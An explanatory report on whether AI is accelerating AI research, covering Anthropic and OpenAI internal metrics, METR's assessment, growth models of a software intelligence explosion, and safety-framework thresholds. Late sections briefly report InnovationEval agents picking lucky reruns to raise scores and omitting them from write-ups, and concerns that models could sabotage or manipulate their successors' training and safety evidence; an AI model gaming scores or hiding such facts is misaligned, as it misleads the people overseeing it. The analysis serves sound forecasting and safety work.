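InnovationEval and similar tests give agents prepared problems. AI companies can also observe what agents do in everyday research, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on this. Most of the figures measure inputs to research, such as code, experiments or hours of agent time. A company can have much more of all three without its models improving at the same rate.

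### Anthropic's code

Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its main codebase. Before the coding agent Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The share doesn't measure how much faster the work goes, because an engineer may spend an hour working out what to change and every line is still credited to Claude. It may be slightly too low, because Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's code and some of the lines not credited to Claude came from automatic tools.

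Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere, it compares the present with 2021–2025, a period that includes the year when output began to rise. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

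Engineers now also use Claude for work that nobody would have done otherwise, such as building exploratory tools and making long-postponed repairs. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but counting them as four years saved would exaggerate their value, because presumably nobody had thought them worth four years of an engineer's time.

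Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues the eightfold figure still implies that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. To see what is in dispute, suppose a researcher used to spend half the day on code and half on everything else, and each result needs a fixed amount of both. Even if code became instant, the researcher could only double the time spent on everything else, so results and the amount of code would double, not rise eightfold.

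Extra code might replace other work. For example, a researcher could build and test five versions of an idea instead of spending a week deciding which is best. The gain could then be well above two. But much of the extra code might also add little. A comment on Kwa's post describes a team that can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

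### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 employees on its research teams to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so it excluded the extra work that inflates the code count. However, respondents had to imagine working without AI, and some had little recent experience of it. One employee wrote that they had not written any code themselves for about five months.

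Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definitions in the question or about their own biases, and developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In the trial described in METR's *Progress Report* (2025), developers took 19 percent longer with the AI tools of early 2025 but believed the tools had made them faster. One likely reason is that developers notice how quickly the code appears and forget the time they spend on instructions, waiting and corrections. Agents have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the misjudgment is still relevant because the 2026 survey relies on the same kind of estimate.

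In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on an earlier staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its objections included the sample size, the framing and level of detail of the questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Small samples are a particular problem for questions about replacing staff. In a July analysis, METR (2026) reports that 4 of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its scaffold. One different answer would have changed that share by more than five percentage points.

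Trials that time people at work avoid these problems but have become harder to run. METR (2026) reported in February that developers' expectations of a speed-up were affecting which work it could study. If developers withhold the tasks where they expect AI to help most, because they don't want to do them by hand, the trial will underestimate the gain. Many developers also run several agents at once. Suppose three agents work at the same time on separate tasks, and each takes two hours, as long as a person would. A study that times each task separately will show no gain, although the developer has finished three tasks in the time of one.

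METR has looked for other ways to estimate the gain. According to METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng used 5,305 records of METR staff working with Claude Code to estimate an upper limit on it.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic also tested research judgment, since speed matters less if the agent works on the wrong thing. It took records of researchers working with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's proposal in 51 percent of the comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64 percent.

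These percentages don't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. Suppose two equally good researchers each choose a good next step 70 percent of the time, independently of each other. If a test includes only moments when the first chose badly, the second will do better in 70 percent of them, even though the second can at best match the first whenever the first chose well.

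Anthropic acknowledges that the selection rules out a like-for-like comparison. To check the judge, it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models' proposals won only about 20 percent of the time. The judge therefore does not simply favour proposals from other Claude models.

The two results can be combined to show how much depends on the selection. If a share $f$ of decisions are mistakes of the first kind and the rest are good choices, the model wins a share

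$$0.64f + 0.20(1-f)$$

of all comparisons. With mistakes at one decision in ten, that is about 24 percent. The model would win half of the comparisons only if researchers went wrong at more than two-thirds of their decisions. This is a rough calculation, because it leaves out ordinary decisions that were neither clearly good nor clearly bad, and the 20 percent figure covers several models.

The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative because both models were tested on the same moments. Each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. A model that can often find a way to recover from a researcher's mistakes could also give researchers a useful second opinion, if they can tell when to take its advice.

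### OpenAI's research organisation

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures how much the company's research staff use agents. By mid-August, agents were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work, or about 25 hours per person per day. That is roughly equivalent to three agents running during office hours or one running day and night. Until June, the agents' total running time had been less than the time staff worked.

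Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described OpenAI's figure as more than three days of research output, but OpenAI measured how long agents ran. An agent that spends six hours failing to fix a bug adds as much to the total as one that fixes it in six hours. Use also varies widely between researchers. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while a tenth used more than $7,000.

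OpenAI also reported figures that relate more directly to research. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025, though its computing capacity also grew a lot over that period. Researchers asked fewer questions in one of the main internal help channels, and one team stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments.

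To find out what the agents were doing, OpenAI sorted their output using Epoch AI's classification of AI research work. The classification divides the work into six phases and is modeled on O\*NET, an established system for describing occupations.

| Phase | Work it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
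| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, operating the models |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, other people's work |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, progress, decisions |

In January, most of the agents' output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a very small share of the output.

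OpenAI measured these shares in tokens, so planning would have a low share even if agents made many of the decisions. An agent can recommend dropping a project in one sentence, while the code for a single experiment may take thousands of tokens. OpenAI says that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, which is better evidence that agents don't make many of the decisions.

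OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not set a success rate or limit how much direction a person may give. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

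Anthropic uses a stricter definition of success, which excludes sessions where the user had to correct the agent. Claude met that standard on 76 percent of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Both companies had an AI system decide which tasks succeeded, and automatic checks can overstate success. METR found that the maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the agent-written fixes that passed SWE-bench's tests.

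An outside measure of OpenAI's engineering also rose. On Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Jaeho Lee and Kwa report that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, merged code that represented very high effort on about 2 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 percent a year later. The measure accounts for effort as well as volume, but it covers only one software product and no research.

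OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these figures, because the work that is hardest to automate takes up a growing share of researchers' time. Computer scientists call this effect Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already seen it with code review.

### How fast Anthropic's models improve

A more direct approach is to measure whether progress from one model to the next is speeding up. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data.

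According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On this index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

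METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, a pace of progress that doubled would have risen by only about 20 percent without AI. This is compatible with researchers' reports of producing four times as much, because the survey covered individual output, while METR estimated the models' progress.

The published version omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed to avoid helping competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on the cause. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, the company told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, it said the speed-up had plausibly exceeded a factor of 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

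In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 may have come from training models to reason at length, rather than from AI doing research. OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained this way, and agents were then too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic's models had no such acceleration in 2024, and the one in late 2025 was of similar size. If agents had added a second doubling on top of the first, some company should by now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and none is. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, so the dispute is about how much AI added.

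### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a measure that does not rely on benchmarks. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. If the model gives the correct token at position $i$ a probability of $p_i$, its loss over $N$ tokens is

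$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of a model that reads "I really like" and has to predict "chocolate". If the model gives that word a probability of 0.5, the loss for the word is 0.69. If it gives a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51, so lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI measured loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

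Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is seven times as fast. This means that the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model assigned to the correct tokens rose at an annual rate of about 2 percent before the change and about 17 percent after it.

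The ratio is so large partly because the earlier progress was so slow. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, but mostly through later stages of training. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that teaches models to solve problems and write code. A sevenfold change in the loss trend therefore does not mean that AI progress became seven times faster.

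GPT-4o introduced a new tokenizer, which changed how OpenAI's models split text and may also have distorted the earlier trend. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures do not correct for this change. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens and an average loss of 0.50 per token, for a total of 50. If a new tokenizer splits the same passage into 90 longer tokens and the model predicts it equally well, the average loss rises to 50/90, or 0.56, even though the model is no worse. Without a correction, this effect would hide some of the progress before 2026 and make the later acceleration look larger. The sample of code is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

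Even if the acceleration is real, we can't tell its cause from the loss, because more computation, better data and better training methods all reduce loss, whether people or agents did the work. In *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, gw (2026) proposes an explanation that doesn't depend on AI contributing to the research. gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of human research at once and use the computing capacity it had built up in the meantime. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had similarly described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. gw does not claim to be certain, but thinks any other explanation should have to be more convincing than this one.

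Data could account for part of the fall too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of the public datasets and training recipes of 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Raschka mentions the simpler possibility that companies are getting better at deciding how much code to include in the training data. OpenAI tested its models on code, so such a change could lower this loss more than it improved the models in general.

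Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against the computation used to train each model. If the 2026 models fell on the same curve as the earlier ones, more computation could explain the drop. If they fell below it, better data or methods must have helped, but it would still be unclear whether people or agents had found them. Answering that requires a record of where each improvement came from. Google DeepMind provided one for a 1 percent cut in Gemini's training time, which it traced to a change AlphaEvolve had made to a single routine.

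## Whether faster research would keep accelerating

AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. Later Gemini models may also train slightly faster because of it, but the reduction doesn't grow. Similarly, if AI tools double the speed of research and then stop improving, research continues at twice the old pace but gets no faster. Research keeps accelerating only if each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner, even as the easy improvements run out.

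METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but one doubling of the pace doesn't show whether another will follow. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though a year is a short time.

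### How slow work limits the total

Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of a whole project when only part of the work gets faster:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and $s$ is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 80 for writing code and running experiments and 20 for choosing directions and checking results. If AI does the coding and experiments ten times faster, they take 8 hours and the project takes 28, for a speed-up of about 3.6. Even if they took no time, the other 20 hours would remain, so the speed-up cannot exceed 5.

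Better AI can raise $p$, the share of the work that AI speeds up, or $s$, the number of times faster that work gets done. With $p$ at 0.8, raising $s$ from 10 to 100 increases the project's overall speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8. Raising $p$ from 0.8 to 0.99 lifts the maximum speed-up from 5 to 100, but with $s$ still at 10 the project runs only 9.2 times as fast. For research to keep accelerating for long, AI would have to take over more kinds of work and also get faster at the work it already does.

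Some evidence suggests that $p$ is rising. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites an Anthropic report that Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work as of August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. This share differs from $p$ because Claude also speeds up work that people lead.

Anthropic argues that research would keep speeding up even if Claude never learned to choose good directions. Its reasons are that people could spend most of their time on that small part of the work, and that most progress in AI comes from routine cycles of scaling something up and fixing what breaks rather than from rare breakthroughs. Under Amdahl's law, the speed-up could be large but would have a limit. If choosing directions took 5 percent of the original time, research could become at most 20 times faster.

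### A growth model for AI research

To study what happens when the research itself improves the researchers, economists use a formula based on work by Charles Jones in 1995:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = k\,R^{\lambda}\,S^{1-\beta}$$

$S$ is the quality of AI software, for example how much useful work it gets out of a given set of chips, and $dS/dt$ is how fast that quality rises. $R$ is research effort, and $k$ is a constant that depends on the units. The exponent $\lambda$, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. With $\lambda = 0.6$, doubling research effort multiplies the rate of progress by only about 1.5.

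The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If $\beta = 0.5$ and research effort stays constant, software that has become four times as good improves at half its earlier percentage rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of easy gains that researchers have already used up, such as removing duplicate text from training data.

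Now suppose AI does all the research and the company adds no chips. Software that gets twice as much work out of each chip provides twice as much research labour, so $R = cS$ for some constant $c$. Substituting this and dividing by $S$ gives the percentage growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = k\,c^{\lambda}\,S^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The growth rate rises as the software improves if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, and falls if $\lambda$ is smaller. The condition for acceleration is usually written as $r > 1$, where $r = \lambda/\beta$ is called the returns to research. Researchers call this acceleration a software intelligence explosion because it needs no new hardware.

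The table shows how $r$ affects the time that $S$ takes to double, with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.6.

| $\beta$ | $r$ | Second doubling compared with the first | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 24% shorter | 1.9 years |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 3.7 years |
| 0.6 | 1 | Same length | 5 years |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 11% longer | 8.3 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good. Growth with an $r$ just above 1 is mathematically an explosion, but it would look much like steady growth for several years. Even when $r$ is below 1, fully automated research could bring rapid progress for a while if the first doubling is quick.

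The formula sends $S$ to infinity in a finite time whenever $r$ is above 1. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, by the research organisation Forethought, points out that real growth would reach a limit first. Forethought also describes two other feedback loops. In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other, AI-controlled robots build more chips. The formula leaves out both loops because it assumes fixed hardware, so progress could accelerate through new hardware even if software alone was not enough.

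### Estimates of the returns

Nobody can observe $\lambda$ and $\beta$ directly, but their ratio can be estimated from past growth. If $S$ grows at a steady percentage rate $g_S$ while research effort grows at $g_R$, the formula requires $\lambda g_R = \beta g_S$, and so

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_S}{g_R}$$

Tadepalli estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while staff at leading AI companies grows by a factor of about 2.4. In continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, which makes $r$ about 1.07. Tadepalli also lists earlier estimates:

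| Estimate | Field | Central value of $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several AI fields | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
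| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Eth and Davidson, working at Forethought, are among the more optimistic about the returns. Most of the other ranges include values above and below 1, so they are consistent with research either speeding up or slowing down. Chess programs and image classifiers may also be poor guides to language models.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that experts disagree so much because existing estimates use flawed data and models. Research effort, for example, is hard to measure. A count of a company's staff leaves out the discoveries the company takes from universities and competitors, and the computing power its staff used, which grew rapidly over the same years. If more computing power caused part of the progress, dividing all of the progress by growth in staff will make $r$ too high.

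### More workers and more kinds of work

The growth model assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Under the growth model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli considers implausible. The same objection applies to copies of a weak AI.

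Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research that AI gets done per unit of computation on tasks it can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. As the general level of AI technology $A$ rises, efficiency grows in proportion to $A^{\eta}$, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks in proportion to $A^{-\mu}$. An explosion then requires two conditions:

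$$\frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} > 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta} > 1$$

If efficiency rises too slowly, the company has too few automated researchers to spread across the newly automated tasks. If capability rises too slowly, the remaining human tasks limit the pace of research, as in Amdahl's law. The number $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another. When $\sigma$ is 0, the limit from human tasks is exactly Amdahl's ceiling of $1/(1-p)$.

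No one has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI automates short tasks before long ones and that the lengths of research tasks follow the same pattern as those of METR's test tasks. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still requires people. Only about 46 percent of the horizon's growth counts towards a software explosion, because the rest came from more computation.

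The estimated capability ratio is 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The efficiency ratio is the 1.07 from the table, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain and describe past AI development.

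The capability ratio may be too high. METR's tasks have clear goals and end points, but agents have made less progress on research that requires judgment. If the last tasks left to humans are hard because nobody can specify them, rather than because they take a long time, longer time horizons will automate fewer of them than Tadepalli assumes.

Self-improving scaffolds, such as those in *Hyperagents*, show that the loop can work on a small scale. But these experiments do not provide an estimate of $r$, because the underlying model stayed the same and later versions may have used more computation per step. To estimate $r$, researchers would have to give every version the same computing budget and measure whether better versions kept finding improvements faster.

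### Can thinking replace computing power?

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes limited computing power as one of the strongest objections to the idea that research would keep accelerating. AI researchers learn what works by training models, which requires chips, and better software does not create more of them. A million automated researchers would still have to share the same machines. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* acknowledges that the condition for continued acceleration, $r > 1$, assumes progress comes from cognitive labour alone.

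Labour can replace some computation. Researchers with little computing time can plan their experiments more carefully, test ideas on smaller models, stop hopeless runs early and study old results. Economists describe how far this can go with the elasticity of substitution. In a simple case with labour $L$ and computing power $C$, both equal to 1 today,

$$R = \left(\tfrac12 L^{\rho} + \tfrac12 C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \text{elasticity} = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

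The next table keeps computing power fixed and shows what additional labour achieves.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times today's | 2 times today's |
| 0.67 | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 6.0 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 30 times | No limit |

If the elasticity is below 1, fixed computing power limits research output, and progress must eventually slow as ideas get harder to find. The limit may be low enough to prevent an explosion or high enough to allow a long acceleration first. If the elasticity is exactly 1, output has no limit but grows only with the square root of labour in this example. An explosion then requires $\lambda/(2\beta) > 1$, so $r$ has to exceed 2, which is higher than all the central estimates above.

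In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity by fitting two versions of the formula to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. According to Tadepalli, their estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution, so the best available data doesn't settle whether there is a bottleneck.

People who doubt the bottleneck argue that the simple formula leads to absurd conclusions. A company might have today's computers but only one researcher, who thinks ten times more slowly than a typical employee. If the formula sets this starting point to 1 and the elasticity is 0.5, hiring any number of brilliant researchers could at most double the company's progress, which hardly anyone would believe. A low ceiling could still be right for today's companies, but only if their current mix of staff and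 chips happens to be near the point where more labour stops helping. The ratio of labour to computing power has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit.

This reply is weaker if progress depends on experiments close to the size of the largest current models. AI companies have far more computing power than they did ten years ago, but their largest models also require far more, so the number of such experiments they can run has changed much less. More efficient training software would let them run more experiments of a given quality, but it would help less if each new generation of methods had to be tested at a larger scale than the last.

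Davidson agrees that methods which help only at large scale weaken the case for a software explosion. Their past benefits came partly from growth in computing power, which would stop if hardware were fixed. Measuring all past progress at today's scale counts the full present benefit of such methods as software progress, though much of it depended on larger machines. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months, too short a time for scale to change much, so their figures would be only slightly too high. He wants companies to publish data that would test this.

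### Data and judgment

A shortage of training data could also slow progress. Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) replies that public training datasets have improved mainly through better filters and ways to generate artificial data. Machine-learning researchers do this work without being experts in the subjects the data covers, so Patel expects that AI could automate it. Davidson also thinks data won't stop an intelligence explosion, according to Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). Whether they are right depends on whether artificial data can also teach skills that are hard to test.

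Patel thinks AI will advance AI research much as it has advanced mathematics, where it has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar award. Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that AI has shown little ability to ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. But AI companies care mainly about whether a training method works, not whether it adds to human understanding. They can also measure success by a model's prediction error on text held out of training, or by how quickly the model masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel therefore expects persistent searching to achieve even more in AI research than in mathematics.

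Cindy Wu, one of the readers whose objections Patel answers, argues that most of the work is in defining a good measure. A system that is optimizing for a poor measure may only learn to exploit it. The InnovationEval agents picked lucky runs to raise their scores, which suggests that this problem occurs in practice. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) also describes a "growing chasm" between what AI achieves on tasks that are easy to check and what it achieves on open-ended ones.

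### What experts expect

Toner and colleagues organised their workshop in July 2025 and published its findings in January 2026. Participants agreed that leading companies already used AI to speed up their research, that this use was increasing, and that they often used new models internally before releasing them. Participants also agreed that extreme outcomes were possible and justified preparation, but disagreed about how likely those outcomes were and whether progress would accelerate or level off.

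Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations will limit how fast it changes society. For example, AI may find promising drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. This argument is more about AI's effects on the rest of society than about the pace of AI research. A company can let agents edit its training code long before hospitals change how they test drugs. Kapoor and colleagues base their doubts about automated research itself on the gap in open-ended work.

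Patel has moved much closer to the view that an intelligence explosion is near. Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months. Patel expected automated research to then fit so much progress into a single year that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030.

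Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful about the feedback loop. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that, within three years, AI will make roughly ten years of progress in six months by using a fixed pool of chips and data much more efficiently. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks an explosion by then is more likely than not, and that AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

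*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, a researcher, gives a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government will arrive within a year if nobody slows development. His forecast covers a shorter period and a more extreme outcome than Erdil's. These numbers are personal judgments, and no estimate of $r$ is precise enough to decide between them.

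### Observations that could settle the dispute

The clearest sign of a feedback loop would be software progress that keeps accelerating from one generation of models to the next without faster growth in staff or computing power. A one-time speed-up would raise the rate of progress only once. To tell the two apart, companies would have to record how much computation their models need to achieve the same results, and how much labour and computing power went into each improvement. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the simulations. When the simulations were ranked by efficiency progress, explosions occurred in 85 percent of the fastest fifth and in none of the slowest fifth.

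A company could test the computing bottleneck directly by giving several teams the same research goal and the same computing power for experiments, but different numbers of agents. If ten times as many agents barely improved the results, the bottleneck would already be strong. Other teams could have the same number of agents and different amounts of computing power. The company should run the experiment at several model sizes, because a result from small models might not apply to the largest ones.

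Open-ended tests of newer models would show whether the share of work that requires people is still shrinking. If expert reviewers begin to accept the agents' papers and the agents choose useful questions without help, the remaining human work will be a weaker reason to doubt that research would keep accelerating. If agents keep improving only on tasks with automatic scores, Amdahl's ceiling will matter more.

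Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not end the disagreement, because people interpret it using different assumptions about how AI research works. If agents do far more work but models improve only a little faster, one person may conclude that human judgment is a lasting limit, while another may expect AI to acquire that judgment soon. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and still found several plausible interpretations for much of it. Forecasts with dates are easier to check. If AI companies still need people to direct their research at the end of 2029, Patel and Kokotajlo will have expected automation too soon, but $r$ could still be above 1.

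## Why safety frameworks treat AI research ability as a warning sign

Forecasters disagree by years about when AI will take over AI research, but several AI companies already have rules for that case in their frontier safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities and the safeguards each one calls for. Most of these abilities could lead to deaths fairly directly, for example by helping an amateur make a biological weapon. The frameworks also list the ability to do AI research, although writing a better optimiser does not in itself harm anyone. Scribner (2026) similarly writes in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that recursive self-improvement is not dangerous in itself, and that safety researchers mainly fear what rogue agents might do once people no longer control the process.

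### How faster research leads to harm

The speed of AI research affects when every other dangerous ability arrives. The AI Security Institute expects automated research to bring forward abilities that can be used for good or harm, such as those needed for cyberattacks or the misuse of biology. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) likewise says that faster AI research could make all the other threats on the company's list develop very quickly. A company that tested only for weapons skills might therefore get little warning before these threats appeared.

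The institute also warns that progress could outpace efforts to measure abilities, assess risks and test safeguards. Suppose a company needs three months to test a new model and fit its safeguards. If a new generation arrives every year, the company finishes nine months before the next one. If research becomes four times as fast but testing doesn't speed up, the next generation arrives just as the tests end. At six times the speed, it arrives after two months, while the company is still testing the previous model.

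People also have fewer chances to notice faults when an agent writes the training code, chooses the data and designs the tests for its successor. The agent's own faults can pass into the new model. Anthropic is concerned that models used widely inside an AI company could manipulate their successors' training and the evidence about whether those successors are safe. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval test, one agent barely mentioned the lucky reruns behind its score and another left them out. A safety report with similar omissions would mislead its readers even if the agent didn't intend to deceive them.

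Finally, anyone who steals the weights of such a model can use it to do AI research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* points out that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, while companies could add the equivalent of millions more by running copies of AI systems in parallel. A thief could run as many copies as its chips allowed and use them to build models without following any safety framework. Google DeepMind (2025) recommended particularly high security for models with this ability, because if the ability spread uncontrolled, society could find the pace of AI development hard to manage.

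These reasons apply at different levels of ability. In 2025, Anthropic thought the danger from a model that could replace a junior researcher came mostly from sabotage inside the company and generally did not depend on theft. Theft matters more once a model can do the work of a whole research organisation.

### The thresholds in December 2026

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become due. Anthropic's current threshold dates from July 2026. The thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* date from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still described that framework in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach. For Google DeepMind, the table quotes the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

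| Threshold | Ability | Comparison point | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement of staff | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Its present research staff | Stronger security, monitoring of all critical development work, alignment tests, risk reports with outside review |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | AI abilities improve twice as fast, plausibly because of automated research | The expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI | The same |
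| OpenAI, High | As much help as a very good mid-career research engineer assisting every researcher | The same researchers in 2024 | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard |
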